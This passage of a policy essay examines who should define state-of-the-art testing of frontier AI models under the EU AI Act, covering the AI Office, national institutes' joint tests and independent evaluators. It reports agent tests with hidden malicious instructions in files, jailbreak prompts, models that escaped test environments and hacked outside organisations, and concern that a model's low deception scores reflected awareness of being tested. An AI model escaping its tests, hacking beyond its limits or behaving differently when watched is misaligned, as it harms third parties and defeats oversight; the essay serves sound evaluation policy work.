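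In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in an interview in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients. Days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

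*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament see a gap in the current rules, which they say do not apply to research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. If the Commission is right, any protocol the Office publishes should cover containment. But if the lawmakers are right, the Office may be unable to require containment checks before a company's first test, however clearly its protocols describe them.

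According to the same report, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The implementing regulation entitles the Commission to almost any kind of access, but a provider that must also obey American law may not be able to give it in time.

### Does the Office have enough people?

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office as a whole had about 125 in October. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. They also wanted the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches leading researchers directly, pays them much more than usual for government and hires them quickly.

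Suppose, as a rough estimate, that ten providers each release three covered models a year, and the Office tests each model for four risks, with two people working for the Code's 20 business days on each risk. That comes to 4,800 working days, which would occupy about 22 of the unit's 36 people full-time at 220 days a year. The other 14 would have to read Model Reports, build tests, write guidance and handle investigations.

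The Office does not have to test every model, though. It can choose a few, hire contractors and appoint outside experts. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Writing a protocol also takes far fewer people than applying it to thirty models.

Keeping the protocol current is a more serious problem. The chairs observed that the Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They proposed a dedicated foresight unit. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, and an Office without such a unit would struggle to say where that is, though it could still recognise a bad test. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also wants more technical staff.

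### Guidance written with the companies it binds

Companies have taken part in most of the Office's work on the Code. They belong to the Network of Evaluators and sit on the Taskforce, and the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the Code as "co-regulatory". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, because providers still partly decide what compliance and safety mean.

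The European Commission can answer that the Code was more than a deal with industry. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a process with nearly 1,000 stakeholders under independent chairs. The Office also needs to hear from companies, since they know which tests break and how much testing costs. The Taskforce is more open than the standards committee JTC 21 because its list of members is published.

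That defence works better for the Code than for later guidance. Outsiders could comment on drafts of the Code, whereas the Taskforce brings together the Office and the companies that have signed it. If they settled a question about testing there, outside researchers might hear about it only afterwards. The Office could largely solve this by publishing draft guidance on evaluation, with its reasons, and inviting comments before the guidance took effect.

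Martino Lena proposes a smaller role for the Office. She points out that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but need not disclose these as decisions. A public taxonomy would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Office could then see that one provider stopped after five attempts and another after fifty, and ask why. The taxonomy would be easier to keep up to date than a list of approved tests, but a provider that disclosed a poor choice would still not know whether the Office would accept it.

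### Defining the test and judging the result

If the Office wrote the protocol, ran the test and prepared the case for a fine, a provider could reasonably worry that the Office would defend its method even when the method was wrong. For example, a software bug in the test harness might produce a false alarm, and the people who chose the harness would then assess the provider's complaint.

The Commission already investigates and decides competition cases, subject to review by the courts, so the arrangement is not unusual in EU law. Providers receive the documents on which the preliminary findings rely, with confidential parts removed, and their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions under strict conditions. But the right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, so a provider's experts might not be able to examine the harness itself, which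 they would need to do to find the bug.

Publishing the protocol in advance would reduce the Office's conflict of interest, because it could not adjust the pass mark after seeing a model's score. The greater danger is that the Office will leave "state of the art" undefined until it accuses a provider of falling short of it.

Politics could also influence the Office's judgement. The EU official who spoke about access to Mythos admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, given how much Europe depends on their technology. Under that kind of pressure, the Office might accept a weak test to avoid a dispute with Washington. A published method would make such leniency easier to detect, as would a second opinion from someone who does not answer to the Commission.

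## The view that national AI institutes set the standard by testing

A national AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could provide that second opinion. No institute has the power to write a protocol for Article 55, but a method can become standard without an order if capable testers use it, publish their software and let others repeat the work. Most of the field may already be running the same hacking test by the time an inspector asks what a normal one looks like.

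An institute has no model to sell, so it gains nothing from an easy test. People who run a method on a dozen models also find bugs in it that nobody would notice by reading a committee's draft.

The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive datasets on weapons and hacking, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Outsiders could then copy the procedure for tests in these areas but would have to write their own tasks.

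### Inspect

The best example of a tool spreading in this way is Inspect, free software for evaluating language models. The UK's AI Security Institute released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. According to its documentation, every evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

If the company in the invented Fifty Locks example wrote its test in Inspect, the dataset would be a table with fifty rows, one per server. One column would hold the instruction to the model, and another would hold the secret string that counts as the right answer.

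The solver is whatever produces the answer. For a list of questions, a single call to the model is enough. For the locks, the company could use a built-in agent, which serves as the harness. The model's commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the tester's own computer. The company can limit messages, tokens, time or cost.

The scorer then checks the answer. One built-in scorer passes an attempt if the secret string appears anywhere in the model's submission. A second model can grade free-text answers. Inspect logs every run, and testers can read what the model did in a log viewer or scan many transcripts at once for refusals and other problems.

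The documentation's example of a hacking test takes about twenty lines of code. The tester can switch to a different company's model by changing one argument in the command.

Inspect standardises how a task reaches the model, how the model calls its tools, and how the log is formatted, so two institutes that use it can run each other's tests and read each other's results. It leaves nearly everything in the protocol open, including the tasks, the version of the model, the instructions, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Two laboratories with very different turn limits could both truthfully report that they had used Inspect.

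It is hard to say how many evaluators use Inspect in 2026. The package includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations and connects to over 20 model providers, and its licence lets anyone use it, including developers. Several institutes used it for the hacking half of a joint test in 2025. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the institutes' international network, suggests Inspect or its Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot, to outside evaluators. The release data in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) still classed the software as beta in May.

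### American guidance

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this work. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.

The main text on method is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. The international network's guide still linked to that draft in July, so NIST had probably not finished the text by then. The draft tells evaluators to define what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark. It also gives principles for designing the protocol, such as making results comparable and controlling costs.

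A companion document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that estimate both how hard each question is and how well each AI system performs. NIST tried this on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods. For Fifty Locks, such an analysis could show how much of the variation in results came from a few very hard servers.

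NIST has also begun testing models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the new programme starts with models that process both images and text, and uses blind data, which developers cannot see in advance. Blind data avoids leaked answers, but it also means that nobody outside NIST can inspect the questions beforehand.

All of the written guidance is voluntary, and NIST describes its aim for the draft as "voluntary adoption". The draft could still gain some indirect force through California's SB 53, which might require a company to explain publicly why it tests differently from NIST. It has no legal status in Europe, but a provider could cite it there as evidence of what competent evaluators do.

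### The International Network's joint tests

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The AI Office, which will judge evaluations under Article 55, represents the EU in the Network.

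The members have published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024 that included results in Swahili and Yoruba. The two later exercises were larger.

| Exercise | Models tested | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the main tests | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language | Ten | Singapore | One reported per language |
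| Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | One closed, one open | 156 per language | Nine | Singapore | One per language |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two open | 119 | Not compared | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Ten per task |

#### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in Farsi or Kiswahili as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot. Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test, using the same settings but slightly different computing environments. A third model judged the answers, and native speakers checked its judgements.

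Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the lessons about method were more useful for later testers. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation was not enough, that testers should try out the judge's instructions before relying on them, and that running tests several times would make results easier to reproduce.

#### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The third exercise, on agents, involved every member except the United States. Its main purpose was to learn how to test agents, not to rank them, so *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) does not name the models.

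In the half that Singapore led, each agent could use simulated tools, for instance to read files or send messages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was easy to carry out carelessly. In one of these tasks, the agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

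The larger, closed model (Model A) behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. The smaller, open one (Model B) averaged 23%. With 156 tasks and one run, a result of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages are weak evidence of a real difference in behaviour.

The scores also mix safety with competence. An agent failed an innocent task if it could not work the tools, even if it did nothing dangerous. Other agents may have seemed safe only because they were incompetent. On the tasks about leaks, Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions written in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in that language as they improved. That is plausible, but eight points is about six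 tasks and could be chance.

Two other models judged the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, but a judge might pass it because the harm was incomplete.

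France and South Korea varied the common method. Under the original instructions, the judge had to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, so the French institute wrote a version without that step. South Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on Model A's safety.

The method had improved since the second exercise. There were two judges instead of one, and the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. But the results on leaks and fraud still came from a single run, despite the earlier lesson about repeating tests.

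The UK led the hacking half of the exercise, which used 40 professional-level challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode. The British, Australian and EU testers first agreed on a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then changed different settings while holding the rest constant.

Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect overall. When the testers removed one of the agents' tools, the agents usually did the same work another way, for example by running system commands from inside a Python program. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. In one set of runs, the two models solved about 68% and 57% of the Intercode tasks but only about 10% and 8% of the Cybench tasks.

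The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Even with ten attempts, the choice of how to combine them mattered. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. A rule that gives credit for a single success would have counted all 45 as solved.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to five million produced almost no extra successes, and returns had started to diminish before one million. Seah and colleagues therefore advise testers to first use a comparable model to find the point where extra tokens stop helping, then set the limit above it. This advice is now more useful than the 2.5 million figure, because a newer model was still making progress at 100 million tokens in the UK institute's simulated network attack of April 2026.

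The testers also found broken tasks. One prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the test environment blocked, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

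#### From joint tests to written guidance

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no further published joint exercise in 2026. The Network instead completed its first common guidance at the time of a July meeting in Seoul.

The guidance's most useful idea is to separate how answers are scored from how they are produced. Evaluators should always score models by the same criteria. But to find out the most a model can do, they may give each model the prompts and settings that suit it best, because identical prompts could put some models at a disadvantage. A standardised protocol written this way could accommodate better elicitation methods as they are developed.

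NAAIMES also warns evaluators not to tune their prompts on the tasks they will report. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. A small agent test such as Fifty Locks would then have at most 15 servers left for the final score, and the confidence interval around a score of 40% would widen from 29–51% to roughly 20–60%. NAAIMES acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

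However, the document covers only automated tests such as question sets. It leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies and the special problems of agents, which a provider would most need guidance on when testing a frontier model. The members intend to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance. Until then, a provider could follow the document closely and still run an inadequate hacking test.

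### Testing by permission

An institute can set a standard for frontier models only if it can test them, and it usually needs the developer's consent to do so. Five of the six main models in the second and third exercises had open weights, so anyone could download and run them, but the most capable models are mostly closed. OpenAI gave the UK institute too little time to complete its work on Astra, and the EU waited months to test Mythos.

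Relying on developers' consent could also affect what testers conclude. Adan and colleagues describe an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, publish their findings, and repeat the tests over time. Drawing on earlier research, they warn that people who rely on a company's infrastructure may avoid conclusions that could lose them future access. An institute in that position might come to accept as normal whatever a developer allows, such as a week of testing without the model's written reasoning.

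A defender of the institutes can reply that the institutes need not run every test themselves. They can develop and publish a method using open models, and the AI Office can then apply it to closed ones, because the AI Act lets the Office demand access. This is a good division of labour, but methods that work on weaker models do not always suit stronger ones, as the token limit showed.

### Whose priorities

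The governments that fund these institutes have different concerns. The US helped to lead the pilot but was absent from the third exercise. The Network has also dropped "safety" from its name, which CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes as a change of mandate. A standard that depends on the institutes' cooperation could weaken whenever a large member loses interest.

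Members also have unequal influence. Adan and colleagues compared what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the leaders also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring instructions. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the exercises, though the records do not show whether they wanted one. So the institutes that controlled the scoring were not always best placed to notice its mistakes, such as the judges' poor performance in Kiswahili.

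These differences make it harder to agree on a common list of tests than on a common method. The UK can give priority to hacking and Kenya to phishing while both keep full logs, repeat their runs and check automated judges against human judgements. EU law determines which risks a provider must assess, so the provider could use the institutes' procedures without adopting their priorities. Variety also improved the tests, since testing only in English would have missed the puzzle about Farsi.

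### Faults that spread with the tool

If most evaluators use the same software, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Default settings are an obvious risk. When Inspect uses a model to grade free-text answers, the model under test grades itself unless the evaluator chooses another grader, and a hurried evaluator may not notice this.

People also copy examples. The Intercode example in Inspect's tutorial stops each attempt after 30 messages. In the Network's hacking tests, successful attempts averaged 28 messages and at least half took fewer than 20, so some must have taken well over 30. A laboratory that copied the tutorial's limit would have recorded those successes as failures.

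Mistakes also spread from one document to another. In their detailed analysis of the hacking tests, Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance and hardly affected Model F's. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, and the summary on the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* page repeats the error. The data support the detailed analysis, so anyone who read only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model needed its temperature set carefully.

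Open software has the advantage that outsiders can find faults and everyone can benefit from the repairs. Private test software may have just as many bugs, with fewer people looking for them. But repairs take time to reach everyone. When the UK AI Security Institute made Inspect's method of reading files from a sandbox more secure, the makers of other compatible sandboxes had to update their code too. Until they did, Inspect could not collect certain recordings of human testers' work on those systems.

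Evaluators could guard against shared faults by occasionally running the same tasks in a second tool, such as Moonshot. NAAIMES also advises them to record the exact version of the code behind each result. If someone later finds a bug, evaluators can identify which published scores it might have affected, although somebody still has to pay to rerun the tests.

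## The view that independent experts should decide

Wide use does not show that a test method is sound, so some researchers want independent experts to decide what counts as state of the art. These experts would check evaluation methods much as scientists check one another's results. The main statement of this view is *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 memo by Luise Eder, Amin Oueslati and 15 colleagues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, produced it with The Future Society.

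### Scrutiny instead of acceptance

Under the Code, the state of the art goes beyond what providers accept among themselves, so Eder and colleagues propose that the wider expert community, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, should validate methods instead. Under their proposal, anyone, including a provider, can advance the state of the art with robust evidence, such as peer review, independent reproduction or structured surveys of expert judgement.

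The case for outside scrutiny is mainly practical, because the glossary doesn't mention outside experts and its wording doesn't require that they decide. A single provider could go beyond best practice by inventing a better test and keeping it to itself. But nobody else could then tell whether the test was better, and the AI Office would have to take the provider's word for it.

### Three criteria, tried on one method

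Eder and colleagues propose three criteria based on precedents in EU law. A method must be available, meaning that providers can carry it out. It must be proportionate, which they describe as being at the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". It must also be verifiable, so that people other than the provider can check the claims about it.

One useful method is to test a version of the model without safety training. Developers call this version "helpful-only" because it answers any request, even a harmful one.

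A large provider could hardly argue that it is unable to give outside testers a helpful-only model, since other developers report having done so. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside experts used one to test their own biological scenarios. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that they had given outside testers such a model.

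Proportionality is harder to apply. One way is to rule out any method that does worse than another without being less burdensome. In the Fifty Locks example, suppose a week with the refusing version opens 4 locks, a week with the helpful-only version opens 12, and a three-week test that first retrains the model on hacking exercises opens 15. This rules out the first method, provided that guarding the more dangerous version adds little burden. The other two remain, because one is quicker and the other opens more locks. To choose between them, Eder and colleagues would use the precautionary principle, which justifies a heavier burden when risks are high or uncertain. This favours the three-week test for a frontier model, but someone still has to judge how many extra weeks three more locks justify.

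The burden of guarding the model is not always small. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack. A provider might prefer to run light tests first and heavier ones only if the results call for them, an approach that *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) links to the Code. This works only if the light tests can detect the danger. If the provider runs them on the version that refuses harmful requests, a low score may just reflect the refusals.

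An outside team with the helpful-only version can verify a result by repeating the test, but most researchers will never get that version. They can check the general method by removing the refusals from an open model and seeing whether its score rises, but they can't check a particular company's figure. They could at least ask for enough detail to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends. Eder and colleagues also allow a provider to disclose a method only in part if full disclosure would create a security risk, which makes independent checks harder.

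The method does reasonably well on all three criteria, yet Charnock and colleagues class it as best practice, one grade below the state of the art. The criteria work well for excluding methods that are wasteful or impossible to carry out or check, but less well for identifying the most advanced of the rest.

### From a claim to a register

Eder and colleagues also propose a three-step process. First, somebody monitors the field for gaps, such as a new risk that existing tests do not cover. Second, anyone can develop a remedy and send the evidence to the AI Office. Third, the Office assesses whether the remedy meets the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel if necessary, and announces the result.

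The test incidents of summer 2026 show how this might work. Monitoring would have revealed that developers had no common way to check whether a model could escape from its test environment. A university laboratory could have submitted a check, with results from several environments in which it had deliberately left a way out. The Office could then have compared the check with what developers were already doing and told every provider whether it now expected such a check.

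The results would go into a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with sensitive details open only to some readers. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* also recommends that there be secure channels for submitting evidence, and that the Panel give scientific opinions when experts disagree. The register would help people outside the companies most. Signatories can already learn what the Office expects through its Taskforce, while a university team that wants to improve on current tests has to guess what they are.

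Under this process the experts supply the evidence but the AI Office still decides. It differs from leaving the matter to the Office because any expert could start the process, and the Office would have to judge the evidence against published criteria. The Office would also have to keep up with changes in testing. EU law on industrial pollution works similarly: factories must use "best available techniques", and the Commission publishes reference documents describing them. The Commission aims to update each document within eight years, which would be far too slow for tests of AI models.

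### The organisations already doing this work

Several outside organisations already produce methods that developers use. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a model by the length of task it can complete. METR also prototyped a way for developers to increase their safeguards as they measure greater capabilities. Many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea, which shows that experts can change how developers assess risk without any legal power.

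METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The companies do give it access and significant free compute, which it needs for its tests. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and the AI Office pays METR for technical assistance on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR therefore already has some influence on how the Office will judge those risks, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much.

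Apollo Research specialises in deceptive behaviour, such as a model hiding its aims from the people overseeing it. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic and GPT-5 for OpenAI before their release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo was concerned that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. A developer that wants to release a model has little reason to look for unwelcome explanations like this one when the model scores well.

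Epoch AI, a non-profit, runs benchmarks on publicly available models, which it can do without the developers' permission. It also builds its own benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only later. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI, so it could still check whether the company's models did better on the problems OpenAI had seen.

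MLCommons is a consortium whose members include large AI and chip companies, so it is less independent of industry than the other three. Its main strength is bringing people together. MLCommons (2025) describes a summit on the reliability of AI agents, held with the Oxford Martin initiative, a French metrology laboratory and others. The 34 organisations that attended had to imagine launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, and decide which evaluations they would want first. This exercise is useful for ordinary business software, but it is very different from testing whether a model could attack a power grid.

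Funding is a common weakness. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. An assessor may still worry about being hired again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum. This would make it harder for one company to punish an assessor for a bad report, but the companies would still control the money collectively unless someone else ran the fund.

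### Three levels of access

Evaluators also need to agree on what a developer should let them see. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. It also recommends that evaluators see, where relevant, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), information about training, the company's own test results and known vulnerabilities. It does not specify exactly when each kind of access is necessary.

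Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap with three levels of access, each matched to a term in the Code. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the model's outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see or change some of the model's inner workings. With white-box access, they can examine all of them.

| Level | Term in the Code | What testers can do | What they learn | Time |
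|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best practice | Query the model, including a helpful-only version; read its reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | State of the art | Also retrain the model on their own data, change how it picks words, see the probabilities it assigns to them | Also its working settings and a detailed account of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
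| 3 | More innovative | Also examine all its internal signals and retrain it towards goals they define | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The probabilities at level 2 can save a lot of testing. Suppose the model assigns a 30% probability to the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A tester who can only ask the question ten times will usually see between one and six right answers, whereas one who can read the probabilities gets the 30% from a single query. The advantage shrinks when the model reasons at length before answering, because different lines of reasoning lead to different probabilities. In a many-step agent task such as Fifty Locks, the probability of any one step is a poor guide to whether the lock will open.

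More access does not always make up for too little time. A team with one week cannot make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports, though seeing the model's output probabilities might help it reach a firm result with fewer attempts. Some hidden behaviour may be very hard to find without white-box access, however long the testers have.

The match between the levels and the Code is less certain than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues classed level 2 as state of the art partly because companies had already given some outsiders those kinds of access, in several cases by 2023. They placed white-box access beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, even though research on open models had found it the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour. Their classification therefore depends heavily on what companies have been willing to offer.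 Under the three criteria in Eder and colleagues' memo, published research could make white-box access state of the art as soon as providers could offer it safely. The Code's own examples of evaluator access include internal signals.

A provider could therefore cite one group of independent experts to justify stopping at level 2, and the AI Office could cite the other to ask for more. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their levels are based on public information and will need updating, and that people can reasonably interpret the Code differently.

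### How far companies let outsiders in

The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight companies, using the companies' publications and survey answers. All the models date from 2025. The time given for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early version of the model | About a week |
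| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and two government institutes | Helpful-only version | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Model with safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | Helpful-only version | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government academy | Helpful-only version | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

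Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside testers less than the four weeks that the Code uses as an example, and it is unclear whether Google DeepMind met it. xAI reported the longest period but did not name its testers, so nobody can confirm the figure with them. Charnock and colleagues, who looked only at public documents, found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

The number of testers can also be a misleading measure of independent testing. One of OpenAI's nine testers was the red team at Microsoft, a major investor in the company. The team may have found real problems, but it would struggle to meet the Code's requirement of financial independence.

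Publication rights matter as much as access, because peer review is impossible if testers cannot describe what they did. OpenAI reviews and approves reports on tests before release, to check accuracy and protect confidential information. Under the contract excerpts it has published, anything a tester creates with an unreleased model is confidential. The Institute reports that testers may publish without approval if they repeat the work on the released model. But the released model has its safeguards on, so they may be unable to reproduce the most worrying results. Google DeepMind keeps more control by having its own staff analyse the testers' material and write the reports.

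Outsiders can sometimes review a company's work instead of repeating it. To estimate what an attacker could do with the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Few outside groups could afford to repeat this, so OpenAI used a process close to peer review. It showed its methods and results to outside reviewers it had chosen, changed the procedure in response to their advice, and published its reasons for rejecting some of that advice.

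### Qualifications, audits and pledges

Giving outside experts more influence requires deciding who qualifies. In June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be under the Code. It wanted people who had run high-quality evaluations or had a strong record of writing about them. The Commission excluded from the discussion the Scientific Panel and the experts it can appoint for its own tests, because separate rules apply to them. A person could therefore count as independent for a company's evaluation but not for the Commission's, or the reverse.

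American rules are moving in a different direction, towards audits, with Illinois turning to annual audits and California to a registry of auditors. An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but a company that releases a new model every few weeks will sell many of them between audits. A registry helps companies and the public find a competent auditor, but does not determine which tests the auditor should expect to see.

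The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor's approval establishes that a test is state of the art only if the auditor has some external measure to compare the test with.

That same month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch tests as they happen and see results left out of published reports, which would largely solve the problem of evaluators having only a week. But evaluators who work in a company's offices, on its computers and beside its staff may come to depend on it. The Code requires operational as well as financial independence, so it matters who employs the evaluators, who can remove them, and whether they can publish without permission.

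### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. A tester who can see the model's probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and one who has studied its safety filters knows how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can reach the model through an interface that never releases its weights, use temporary accounts, and read sensitive documents in a supervised room.

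These precautions protect the company's secrets from the tester, but they help less when the model itself causes the problem. A confidentiality agreement, for example, does not stop a model from attacking another company's server. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests. OpenAI partly blamed how the tests were set up.

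Developers' own tests also went wrong that summer, so the incidents are a better reason to require containment skills of evaluators than to keep all testing in-house. A small non-profit may find that requirement expensive to meet. A developer could provide a secure test environment instead, but it would then control part of the test, and the evaluators would have to check for themselves that the environment had not caused a low score.

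### Required or encouraged

The strongest opposition to compulsory outside testing came in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register. It asks the drafters to encourage outside assessment but not require it, citing Recital 114 of the AI Act, which mentions internal and external testing "as appropriate". It also argues that qualified assessors are few, evaluation science is young, and nobody yet has well-founded criteria for judging whether an outside test is valid.

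The Frontier Model Forum (2025) takes a similar position in its technical report on third-party assessments. The Forum accepts that outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods and supply missing expertise, but describes such assessments as something to use "where appropriate". By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), an entry in the same German register, calls for the Code to require testing by qualified independent third parties.

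The legal argument is fairly weak, because "as appropriate" leaves open who decides what is appropriate. The Code is also voluntary, so its drafters could ask signatories for more than the Act spells out.

The argument about scarcity is stronger. Under the same rough assumptions that put the AI Office's workload at 22 full-time testers, outside evaluators would need about as many people to cover every new model. METR alone lists more than two dozen technical staff, so finding that many is possible. But an expert on deceptive models cannot fill in for a virologist, and several companies may release models in the same month. Requiring outside evaluation would also give evaluators steadier work and a reason to train more people, whereas merely encouraging it would leave them dependent on each company's goodwill.

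The final Code moved partway towards the industry's position. The submission proposed encouraging outside assessment only when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. The Code's two exemptions resemble the first and third conditions, but the drafters did not adopt the second, which would have let most large developers rely on their own staff. That was sensible, because a company with expertise in a risk can still be wrong about its own model.

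The industry submission also objected to treating a doctorate as a sign of a qualified evaluator, arguing that nobody had shown it made a difference. The Code kept the doctorate as one of several examples. The AI Office could test whether a doctorate matters by giving several teams a model trained to conceal a particular skill and recording which teams found the skill.

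## The view that evaluation is not yet ready for standards

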